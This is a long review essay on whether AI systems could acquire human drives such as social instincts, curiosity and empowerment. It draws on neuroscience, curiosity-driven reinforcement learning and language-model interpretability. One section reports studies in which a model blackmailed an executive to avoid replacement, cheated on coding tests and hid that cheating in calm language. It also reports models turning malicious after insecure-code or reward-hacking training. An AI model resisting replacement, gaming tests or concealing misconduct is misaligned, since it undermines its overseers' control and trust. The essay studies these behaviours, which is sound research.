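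The argument has to show that social instincts are harder to copy than other parts of the brain, including the cortex's learning algorithm, which nobody has copied yet either. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, Byrnes says that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain as a whole. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. In *Two subsystems*, he argues that researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer both subsystems well enough for brain-like AGI within the next decade or two. This is consistent with the view that the steering subsystem is the hard part, because "well enough for brain-like AGI" leaves out most social instincts, which he thinks an AGI can do without.

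### Attempts to infer the brain's reward functions

Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone, reviewed how neuroscience could help make AI safe. They considered whether researchers could work out what the brain rewards without first understanding every circuit. They call the idea promising but challenging, and most of the methods they discuss have run into serious problems.

One method is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network's internal activity best predicts recordings from part of a brain. If a network trained to recognise objects predicts the recordings best, that part of the brain may be learning something similar. Each task has a loss function, a number that the network learns to make as small as possible, so a good match would be a clue to the brain's own loss function.

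Networks trained with very different loss functions can match the brain equally well. In one study that Mineault and colleagues describe, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so they can't have been translating German. Scores on nine sets of visual recordings had also barely improved in six years. These comparisons are mostly about perception and language, so they would reveal little about why people want friends.

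Other methods look for rewards directly. The most common is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A man who always helps his neighbours may enjoy seeing them happy, enjoy their gratitude, or expect favours in return. As with the AI that seeks praise, we could distinguish these motives only by changing the circumstances, for example by giving him a chance to help anonymously. The method also assumes that people are more rational than they are, and it works well only in simple environments.

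Recordings from the brain might narrow down the possibilities. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In a standard model of learning, the error is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that the animal has just received, V(s) is the total future reward that it expected in its previous situation, and V(s′) is what it expects now. The number γ is usually slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If researchers could measure δ and estimate both values of V, they could rearrange the equation to find r:

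r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Mineault and colleagues think this might work but would require care, because dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and their signals vary with the animal's internal state and over time. Even a perfect measurement would give only the size of a reward at one moment. A researcher who found that a smile was worth 3 units to someone would still not know whether an AI's reward function should respond to the smile, to the happiness behind it or to having caused it.

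The remaining option is to trace the circuits themselves, as researchers have begun to do in fruit flies and for some social needs in mice. Mineault and colleagues report that scientists understand the reward pathways for food relatively well, partly because obesity drugs target them, but know little about the rewards behind social instincts, affection and parental care. They also note that the brain's reward function has many parts, that some rewards shrink as the animal gets more of them, and that the whole function changes over a lifetime. A single formula copied from one adult would miss much of this.

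Since that review, Chen and Macosko have argued for cataloguing the steering subsystem's circuits one type at a time, because they doubt that a few shared principles will explain them all. In 2025, Byrnes developed his hypothesis in two more essays, on Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he writes that he now treats the design of reward functions as a research priority alongside reverse-engineering human social instincts. These works make it clearer what to look for, but none reports a measured reward function for a human social drive.

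Byrnes suggests an experiment that could test part of his theory. Researchers would first find the neurons of one innate detector, such as the one for faces, and trace where those neurons send their signals. They would then check each destination for cells that become active whenever the animal sees, hears or smells another member of its species. His best guess is that these cells are in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus that often plays a role in social behaviour.

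## Humanlike drives learned from human data

An AI that learns to imitate people can behave as if it had human drives, even if nobody has worked out the brain's reward function.

### How predicting people produces humanlike behaviour

A language model starts by learning to predict human text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training adjusts the model to make this number small:

loss = −log p(next word | previous words)

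Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The formula doesn't reward the model for being liked or for beating a rival. But people's desires to be liked and to beat rivals affect what they write, so a model that represents those desires makes better predictions.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the version trained only to predict text. The model completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, the model has to represent what each character wants.

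Developers then post-train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already play. This would explain why assistants have humanlike traits that their developers had no obvious reason to reward. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes writes as if it is panicking while it plays Pokémon, and it seems to play worse at those times. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

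Human writing also includes stories about fictional machines, so an AI trained on it could pick up motives that no human has ever had. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. This is weak evidence of a real goal, because the researchers' phrase already implied that the model had one.

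### Cannell and Byrnes on the origin of social motives

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks humans also learn most of their social motives. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that curiosity, fun and the desire for status come from empowerment, which roughly means keeping many options open. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and a group of motives that includes empathy and love.

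Empowerment has an exact definition. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin and colleagues, defines it as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. In simplified notation:

E = max I(A; S)

A is a series of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each series of actions always has the same result, the empowerment E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. An agent that can reach 16 distinguishable places has an empowerment of 4 bits, which falls to 1 bit if someone locks it in a cupboard where it can reach only two.

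Cannell cites simulated agents that maximised approximations of this quantity. They moved to the centres of rooms, used keys, escaped predators and learned to run. But their worlds were simple, and some of the agents started with a correct model of them. The definition also gives a high score to an agent in front of a mirror, because it controls much of what it sees, even if it has little power over anything else. Cannell would fix this by measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its own senses.

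Byrnes disagrees with Cannell in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies. Byrnes thinks that fairness, guilt, pride and revenge depend on innate reactions. People seek revenge because they feel a burning desire for it, sometimes even when it ruins their other plans, not because they have worked out that a fearsome reputation is useful.

Cannell accepts that anger and its link to injustice are innate. But he thinks revenge is just what people plan when they are angry, and guilt is regret combined with empathy. He explains status-seeking by how children learn to control their surroundings. A child discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods determine much of what happens to it, so it tries to influence them, just as it earlier learned to move its own arms.

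Byrnes replies that an infant can't calculate what will empower it. Even an adult deciding whether to carry a lock pick has to know whether they will spend the afternoon in a city or on a mountain, and a newborn knows almost nothing about its future. Cannell answers that an estimate of empowerment only has to use what the learner already knows, so a newborn's estimate would be about things like flailing its limbs.

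According to Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), Abel proved that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity (roughly, how much its observations can influence what it does). A learner needs plasticity, so empowerment probably can't be the only thing a good learner maximises. This newer result limits the simplest version of Cannell's view, but he can accept it because he also gives curiosity a large role.

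Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than they seem to. Both think a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Byrnes guesses that people have about 30 innate social reactions and that Cannell would say about 5. Byrnes later hypothesized that one circuit produces several social instincts, which brings him closer to Cannell, but he still thinks the desire to be liked is innate.

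Several kinds of observation would favour Byrnes:

- The behaviour appears before the animal could have learned it. Baby mice run from the first bird they see.
- It continues where it brings no advantage, as when people get angry at fictional characters.
- It comes with an involuntary expression, such as laughter.
- Stimulating particular cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem produces it.

Some patients felt shame when doctors stimulated this part of the brain, which is some evidence for his view. But he knows of no place where stimulation makes people feel high-status. He also argues that genes affect how much people care about status, but Cannell replies that genes might only set the balance between curiosity and empowerment.

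The strongest support for Cannell's view would come from an artificial agent that started with only curiosity, empowerment and a few basic emotions such as empathy and anger. If it grew up among other agents and came to show pride, guilt and a sense of fairness, even when that left it worse off, this would show that those motives don't need circuits of their own. Researchers could also run a smaller test by simulating the same general learner in different bodies. Byrnes says newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans never do, which he takes as evidence of different innate drives. Cannell thinks the same learner would flap in a bat's body and flail in a baby's.

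Today's language models can't settle the argument. They learned from people who already had these motives, wherever the motives came from.

Cannell also proposes building AI that maximises human empowerment instead of its own. In an experiment he cites, by Franzmeyer and colleagues, an artificial assistant tried to increase the options of another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. The assistant opened a door for the leader and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way of a reward. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the leader from entering a tunnel where the leader would have fewer options. Byrnes fears a similar problem on a larger scale, because such an AI wouldn't want people to spend their power on friendship, beauty or fun. Cannell thinks designers could avoid this by having the AI also learn what people value in the short term. An empowerment drive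 aimed at others might therefore replace some of what kindness does, but the AI would also need some way to determine when to let people use their options.

### Emotion representations in language models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find what it had learned about human emotions. They all work at Anthropic, which makes the model.

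The researchers began with 171 emotion words. For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text, which left a vector, or direction in the model's activity, for each emotion.

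The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was running, a technique called steering:

h′ = h + αNv

Here h is the model's internal activity at one point, v is the emotion vector, N is the typical size of the activity there, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the activity away from the emotion.

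The researchers steered the model during two tests of misconduct. In one, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In the other, it had to write a program that added up a list faster than was realistically possible, and it could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated when steered at strength 0.05 in either direction.

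| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Less desperate | 0% | 0% |
| More calm | 0% | 0% |
| Less calm | 66% | 100% |

The model's rate of cheating on seven impossible programming tasks rose from about 5% when the researchers strongly suppressed desperation to about 70% when they strongly increased it. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone.

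Strengthening either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so not every unpleasant emotion makes it more likely. Strengthening anger moderately increased blackmail, but strengthening it further led the model to reveal the executive's secret to the whole company, which lost the model its leverage. Strengthening "loving" made the model more likely to flatter users and go along with their delusions, and weakening it made the model harsher.

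These experiments are good evidence that the vectors influence behaviour, but weaker evidence about how much emotion representations matter in ordinary use, because steering changes the model's activity artificially. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that, without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in prompts that led to more blackmail, but they compared only six versions of the prompt.

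Other researchers have found similar representations in other models. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), steering produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of test cases. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion representations point in consistent directions across languages, although steering worked less well in Hindi than in some other languages. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models, and steering changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. It also had side effects, such as making one multilingual model produce Chinese words.

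Finding a representation of an emotion in a model is easier than showing that it affects the model's output. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that researchers may be able to read an emotion from a model's activity even if shifting the activity towards that emotion doesn't change the tone of the output. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) notes that successfully moving a single vector from one model to another doesn't show that the two models organise emotions in the same way.

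None of this shows that a language model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that their experiments don't address subjective experience. The model uses the same vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. These vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. To look for a lasting mood of this kind, the researchers trained a classifier. It seemed to detect hidden emotions, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. The model could still recover a character's mood from earlier text when that mood becomes relevant.

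The results also don't show that the model has a drive behind each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues expect language models to represent hunger too, but a model that represents hunger doesn't need food. Similarly, a representation of desperation can make the model act like a desperate person even if it has nothing like the circuits that make people desperate.

### How later training changes imitated drives

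Developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which could strengthen an imitated trait, weaken it or leave it alone. A simple model shows when each should happen. Suppose the developers reward good answers but penalise the AI for drifting away from its original behaviour. The ideal result is:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(R/β)

R is the reward for an answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. If an AI originally gives three vain answers for every modest one, and both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 3 to 1. If modest answers earn 2β more, the ratio becomes about 3 to 7. Imitated traits should therefore survive when they don't affect reward, but when the penalty is weak, even small differences in reward can remove them. Real training only approximates this, and it can change traits that nobody meant to reward or punish.

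Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base model with the finished one. The two had similar patterns of emotion-vector activity in response to neutral prompts (a correlation of 0.83), but the correlation fell to 0.67 for emotionally difficult prompts. Post-training increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and reduced that of vectors such as "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The two models also had similar preferences among activities, except that the finished model liked harmful ones less.

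In the clearest example, a user called the model basically perfect. The base model replied that it was flattered, but the post-trained model replied that the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Post-training had changed the character's reaction to praise, but the new reaction was also a human one.

These comparisons cover one model and depend on each vector meaning the same thing before and after training. They also don't show what much longer reinforcement learning would do.

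Narrow training can change a model's character in surprisingly broad ways. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, and it then expressed a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues think this happens because someone who secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious, so training makes the whole character more malicious. In support, they note that the effect disappears if the user asks for insecure code during training, because writing it is then a sign of obedience.

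Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. In work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Sofroniew and colleagues, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research. Imitated traits seem to occur together, so developers who reward one may get others they didn't want.

Training can also hide a trait without removing it. When Sofroniew and colleagues made the model more desperate, it sometimes cheated while writing in calm, professional language. They worry that penalising emotional language would teach models to conceal the underlying representations. If an AI stopped boasting, developers might wrongly conclude that it no longer cared about its reputation.

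### A brain-like learner with and without human data

The effect of human data on a brain-like AI depends on which part of the AI learns from it. Suppose the AI has a world model that learns by prediction and a separate part that learns from reward which actions to take. If only the world model learns from human writing, the AI could understand shame as well as the sociopaths Byrnes describes do, and be as little moved by it as they are.

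If engineers also train the AI to act as people do, it will start with human habits. It might apologise when someone points out a mistake, although nothing in its reward function makes shame unpleasant. Reward would then reshape the habit. If apologies kept winning back customers, the AI might come to value them for their own sake, by the process that Herd and colleagues describe in people. If apologies only took up time, it would probably stop making them.

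Cannell expects AI to absorb human values because it will learn from data about the human world. Byrnes expects the reward function to matter more than the data. He thinks brain-like learners with 1,000 different reward functions could develop 1,000 wildly different sets of desires, though instrumental convergence might make them act alike for a while. The experiments on language models support Cannell's view only for AI that learns its behaviour by imitation. They provide much less evidence about an AI that spends years learning from reward.

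A brain-like AI that learned only from its own experience would start with no human habits. It might learn to apologise if people punished it for not doing so, but it would have no reason to apologise to someone who couldn't affect it. An AI that learned to act from human examples might apologise even to that person, at least until further training changed the habit.

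## Curiosity and intrinsic motivation

Curiosity is probably the easiest human drive to build into an AI, because engineers can base the reward on numbers the learner already has, such as how wrong its last prediction was. Unlike a reward for winning praise, this doesn't require a way to recognise people and work out what they think, so the symbol grounding problem hardly arises.

Psychologists treat curiosity as a form of intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake. A student who does maths homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated, while one who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stricter definition, in which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean.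 The same formula can therefore work in a maze, a video game or a robot.

Copying the brain's ability to predict wouldn't be enough to make an AI curious. A weather model learns to make better predictions, but it never goes looking for strange weather. A curious learner also needs a reward that depends on its predictions and influences what it does next. (Active inference, a theory covered in the next section, derives information-seeking in a different way.)

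### Three ways to reward curiosity

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. If an agent gets a reward only at the end of a maze, it may never reach the end by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers can help by adding a second reward:

r = e + i

Here e is the extrinsic reward for the task, i is the intrinsic reward for curiosity, and r is the total the agent tries to maximise.

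Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, based i on the agent's prediction error:

i = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here, s′ is what the agent sees after it acts, φ(s′) is a list of numbers that summarises it, φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that list, and η scales the reward. The bars and the square mean that we subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the results.

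The agent predicts a summary instead of every pixel. Leaves moving in a breeze are almost impossible to predict, so an agent that tried to predict every pixel would stay curious about them forever. Pathak and colleagues trained the network that produces the summary to identify the agent's last action from the views before and after it. The leaves don't help identify the action, so this training doesn't encourage the network to include them in the summary.

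The curious agent was tested in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the game rewarded it only for finding a vest. When it started 270 steps from the vest, it learned to find the vest in every run, while an otherwise similar agent without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of runs, though each method was run only three times.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent something stranger to predict:

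i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is what the agent sees, f is a neural network with random settings that never change, and f̂ is a second network that learns to copy f's output. The output of f is meaningless, but f̂ gets better at copying it for the kinds of scene it has seen often. A large error therefore suggests that the agent has found something new.

Burda and colleagues chose this task because prediction errors have several causes. The agent may have seen too few examples, the outcome may depend on chance, the agent may lack the information or ability to predict it, or the learning process may have failed. Only the first is a good reason to explore. The random network always gives the same output for the same picture, so chance shouldn't matter. A similar network can in principle copy it, so a lack of information or ability shouldn't matter either.

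The third approach rewards improvement instead of error. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, first rewarded agents for their errors and switched to rewarding improvement in 1991. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) defines how interesting something is as a rate of change:

I ∝ dB/dt

B is how simple the observer finds the data, or how well the observer can compress them, and I is how fast B is rising. The value of I is zero for someone in a dark room, who has nothing left to learn, and for someone watching white noise, who can't learn to predict it.

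Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe robots that use a version based on prediction:

i = average recent error − average error expected soon

Suppose a robot can either watch static on a television or stack blocks. The errors in this table are invented.

| Activity | Recent error | Expected error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
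|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stacking blocks | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A robot rewarded for expected prediction error will watch static, because static stays unpredictable. If it is rewarded for progress instead, it will stack blocks until it stops improving, and then look for something else to do.

A robot rewarded for making progress can get that reward without learning anything if it measures progress by comparing its latest errors with the ones before. When it switches from watching static to stacking blocks, its error can fall from 10 to 6. It would then get a reward of 4 for changing activity, which is more than it could get by learning to stack. Oudeyer and colleagues avoid this by comparing each error with earlier errors in similar situations. They put a robot with this kind of curiosity on a baby's play mat, and it began with things that were easy to learn,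 moved gradually to harder ones and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of curiosity rewards is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of deadly obstacles. Its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Before 2018, the best methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state found about half of the first level's 24 rooms.

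Burda and colleagues compared their random-network reward with no curiosity reward and with a reward for errors in predicting what would happen next. Most of their training runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of play at normal speed.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with the random-network reward | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent with no curiosity reward | 2,497 |
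| Agent with a reward for errors about what happens next | 400 |

Their best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Even without reward from the game, curious agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. This was strong evidence that a simple, general formula could do much of what curiosity does for a human player.

In *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, the curious agent found no positive rewards, and in *Private Eye* it scored 8,666 against a human average of 69,571. It also struggled with long-term planning in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors. The agent usually used its keys on the first doors it found, because opening them brought an immediate reward.

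Curiosity also drew agents toward danger in some cases and away from it in others. Once the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed relatively new to the agent because they are hard to reach. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a companion paper from the same year, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and others let agents play with no reward except curiosity and no signal that a game had ended. The agents learned to stay alive because dying sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict. They had no other reason to avoid death, and would presumably have sought it if it had been interesting enough.

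According to *BYOL-Explore* (2022), a later agent outperformed both earlier methods on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. The agent used a single prediction error both to learn about its world and to reward its curiosity.

### The noisy TV problem

In one thought experiment, an agent that gets a reward for prediction errors finds a television showing random noise. The agent can never learn to predict the noise, so it keeps getting rewards and never leaves. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

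Pathak and colleagues tested a mild version by replacing 40% of what their Doom agent saw with white noise. The agent still found the vest every time, while one that tried to predict every pixel did much worse. But the agent's actions didn't affect the noise, so its summary could leave it out.

A television with a remote control is harder to ignore. In the large-scale study, the researchers put one in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television. They learned far more slowly with it, though some succeeded when the experiment ran long enough. The summary had to include the television because the picture helped to show which action the agent had taken.

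The agent that scored only 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge* had run into a version of the noisy-TV problem. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It spent its time moving back and forth between two rooms. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that a robot that seeks unpredictable events might similarly keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

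The random-network reward avoids the doorway problem, but a screen that kept showing new pictures might still hold the agent's attention. Rewarding progress in prediction is a better solution in principle, because an agent can't get better at predicting noise. But measuring progress takes a lot of computation, and to tell whether something is random or just hard to predict, an agent may have to study it for a long time.

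Language models could run into the same problem. Suppose developers wanted a model to try unusual solutions to maths problems and gave it a bonus for writing text that was hard for it to predict. It could earn the bonus by writing gibberish. Developers would need to give the bonus only for answers that were also correct, or measure whether the model learned anything from its answers.

### What a general formula leaves out

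Behaviour driven by curiosity alone can look purposeful. In the large-scale study, curious agents collected more points than randomly acting ones in 70% to 75% of the 48 Atari games, depending on how they summarised the screen, though in a few games they did worse. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies became so long that they broke the program running the game. The researchers point out that people design games to lead players from one new thing to the next. The world outside games contains far more patterns that nobody arranged for a player to find.

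People don't explore all of those patterns equally. Most would rather learn whether their neighbour is having an affair than how many bricks are in the neighbour's wall, even if they could find out either. Byrnes would guide an AI's curiosity with something like a newborn's built-in attention to faces and voices, to keep it from studying things like clouds indefinitely.

Cannell disagrees. He argues that babies hear so much speech that any good learner would form a model of it, so an innate speech detector could at most speed up the learning. This argument is strong for babies, who can't avoid hearing speech, but weaker for an AI that chooses its own data, since it could spend all its time studying something else, such as clouds. Even so, people might attract such an AI without any special drive, because they are complicated and respond to what it does, so it would have plenty to learn from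 them.

We don't know which formula, if any, human curiosity follows. *Curiosity-based learning in infants* lists learning progress as one of several possible mechanisms, and notes how little research there is on curiosity in infants. People find both darkness and static boring, which suggests that they don't simply seek prediction errors. Schmidhuber recalls grinning whenever he managed to juggle for a little longer, and seeing his daughter grin the same way when she first stood up. These observations fit a reward for progress, but they could also fit a reward for gaining control.

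Engineers could imitate the human bias by giving some subjects more weight:

i = w × progress

If w is 1 for most things and 3 for speech, an AI that is improving by 2 units at stacking blocks and by 1 unit at understanding a conversation will listen to the conversation. If the speech detector mistakes a looping advertisement for a person, the AI will soon learn the advertisement by heart and stop making progress, so the reward will end. If the AI were rewarded for hearing any speech, the reward would continue for as long as the advertisement played.

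An AI with only the general formula would lose the affection and embarrassment that shape people's curiosity about each other, as well as a guide to what is worth learning. It might study someone closely and then lose interest once it could predict them, whereas people stay interested in old friends whose stories they already know. It might also read private messages because they were informative, without the embarrassment that stops most people. Adding the weight w would make the AI look at people more often, but it wouldn't supply either feeling.

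People also have feelings about curiosity itself. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that people enjoy being curious, approve of that enjoyment and may feel a kinship with a raccoon trying to open a container. They think each reaction needs additional machinery in the brain. None of the three formulas includes this machinery.

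### Whether curiosity would last

Byrnes thinks programmers could probably switch off the curiosity drive once an AI had learned how useful new information is. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about superintelligent AI, and also suggest that an AI might remove the drive itself. They say a mind can decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much learning something is likely to improve its decisions. Suppose an AI notices an odd patch of soil. If digging there uses 1 unit of resources and has a 1 in 50 chance of revealing something worth 100 units, the average return is 2 units, which is more than the digging uses. The AI should therefore dig, even if it doesn't enjoy digging or wonder what is there.

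One objection to relying on an AI's estimates of what is worth investigating is that some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have estimated. One reply is that the AI could learn from past cases that certain kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and set aside some time for them. Human curiosity does much the same thing, but evolution adjusted it for a world without science. For example, many people find the story of Thor throwing lightning bolts more interesting than the equations that explain lightning. An AI could update its estimates much faster than evolution can change a drive.

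This argument shows that an intelligent mind doesn't have to value curiosity for its own sake, but it doesn't explain how a mind that knows nothing could start learning. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, which makes much the same case, raises this objection and expects powerful AI to have curiosity drives by default because they are an effective way to learn. Schmidhuber thinks designers should build curiosity in. He accepts that an ideal learner would discover by itself that exploring is useful, but says it might need an enormous amount of computation to do so.

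Another commenter on the essay thinks an AI might not need curiosity even at the beginning. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, but engineers could copy everything one robot cat had learned into the next. In a large group of robots, each could stubbornly follow a different theory until it succeeded or destroyed itself, and share what it learned with the rest. The group would explore well even though none of its members was curious. Language models already benefit in a similar way, because they learn from the writing of people who did the exploring.

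This is a good reason to doubt that every AI needs its own curiosity. But an AI can copy a skill only after some earlier system has learned it, and human writing doesn't cover what humans haven't discovered. A brain-like AI that was the first of its kind and learned mostly from its own experience would be in much the same position as the kitten.

I find Byrnes's claim that programmers could switch the drive off more convincing than the suggestion that the AI would do so itself.

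Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the same piece that an AI whose only goal was to make titanium cubes would refuse to become an AI that wanted happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake should refuse to give up its curiosity, since losing it would lead to fewer discoveries. It would have a reason to remove the drive only if it cared more about other goals and saw curiosity as a distraction from them.

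Switching off the curiosity reward might not end the behaviour either, because after years of exploring, an AI might value exploration for its own sake, by the process that Herd and colleagues describe. But a curiosity reward can also fade without anyone switching it off. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* using only curiosity, and on the third level it covered an average distance of 319. When they continued its training there, still using only curiosity, the distance fell to 98. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from.

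To test whether an AI still had a curiosity drive, researchers could offer it a puzzle unrelated to its other goals and require it to give up a small reward to see the answer. An AI that wanted information only as a means to other goals should decline if it was sure the answer would never be useful. An AI that wanted information for its own sake might accept.

Some hope that a curious AI would keep humanity around because people are interesting. But an AI that studied people only as a means to other goals would stop once further study was no longer worth the resources. Even a lasting curiosity drive would offer little protection, because keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy it, as *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* points out.

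## Drives that follow from predictive processing and homeostasis

The curiosity methods in the last section all add a reward for new information. In active inference, a theory of how brains perceive and act, the search for information follows from a more general rule about prediction.

### Prediction, action and free energy

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and uses the errors to improve its model of the world. If you lift a milk carton that you think is full and it flies upward, you learn from the error that it was nearly empty. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others extended this idea into active inference, in which action can also reduce errors. If you expect to be warm but feel cold, you can either change your expectation or put on a coat to warm up.

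An active inference agent tries to minimise its free energy, a measure of how badly its model fits what it senses. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives this formula:

F = E[ log Q(s) − log P(o, s) ]

Here o is what the agent senses, s is the hidden state of the world, Q(s) is the agent's belief about that state, and P(o, s) is the probability of o and s together under the agent's model. E is the average over the states the agent considers possible.

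The surprise of an observation o is −log P(o), which is large when the agent's model gives the observation a low probability. The agent usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible state of the world. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never less than the surprise, so an agent that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

To choose between actions, the agent has to think about observations it hasn't made yet. It therefore picks the action a with the lowest expected free energy:

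G(a) = −(expected information gain) − E[log P̃(o)]

The information gain is how much the agent's beliefs will change once it sees what happens. P̃(o) is a preference distribution, which gives high probabilities to the observations the agent likes. Because of the minus signs, the agent looks for the action with the highest sum of the two parts.

Suppose an agent can eat at a familiar café, where 80% of the meals are good, or at a new one. It thinks the new café is equally likely to serve only good meals or only bad ones, so one meal there would give it 1 bit of information. It has nothing left to learn about the familiar café. The table shows its choice when it has a mild preference for good meals (P̃ is 0.8 for good and 0.2 for bad) and when it has a strong one (0.99 and 0.01). Logarithms are base 2, and higher totals are better.

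| | Familiar café | New café |
|---|---|---|
| Information part | 0 | 1 |
| Preference part, mild preference | −0.72 | −1.32 |
| Total, mild preference | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| Preference part, strong preference | −1.34 | −3.33 |
| Total, strong preference | −1.34 | −2.33 |

With only the preference part, the agent would choose the familiar café in both cases. With only the information part, it would always choose the new one. With both parts, it would try the new café only if its preferences were mild. After one visit, the agent has nothing more to learn about the new café, so it will go back only if the meal was good.

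### The dark room problem

An agent that wants to avoid surprise should seemingly find a dark, silent room and stay there. Sun and Firestone (2020) revived this old objection, known as the dark room problem.

One reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that natural selection can give an animal innate expectations, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. Suppose an agent's model gives starvation a probability of 1 in 1,000. The agent can perfectly predict what it will see in the dark room, but once it starts to starve, each sign of starvation carries about 10 bits of surprise. A different animal might be content there, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a bat.

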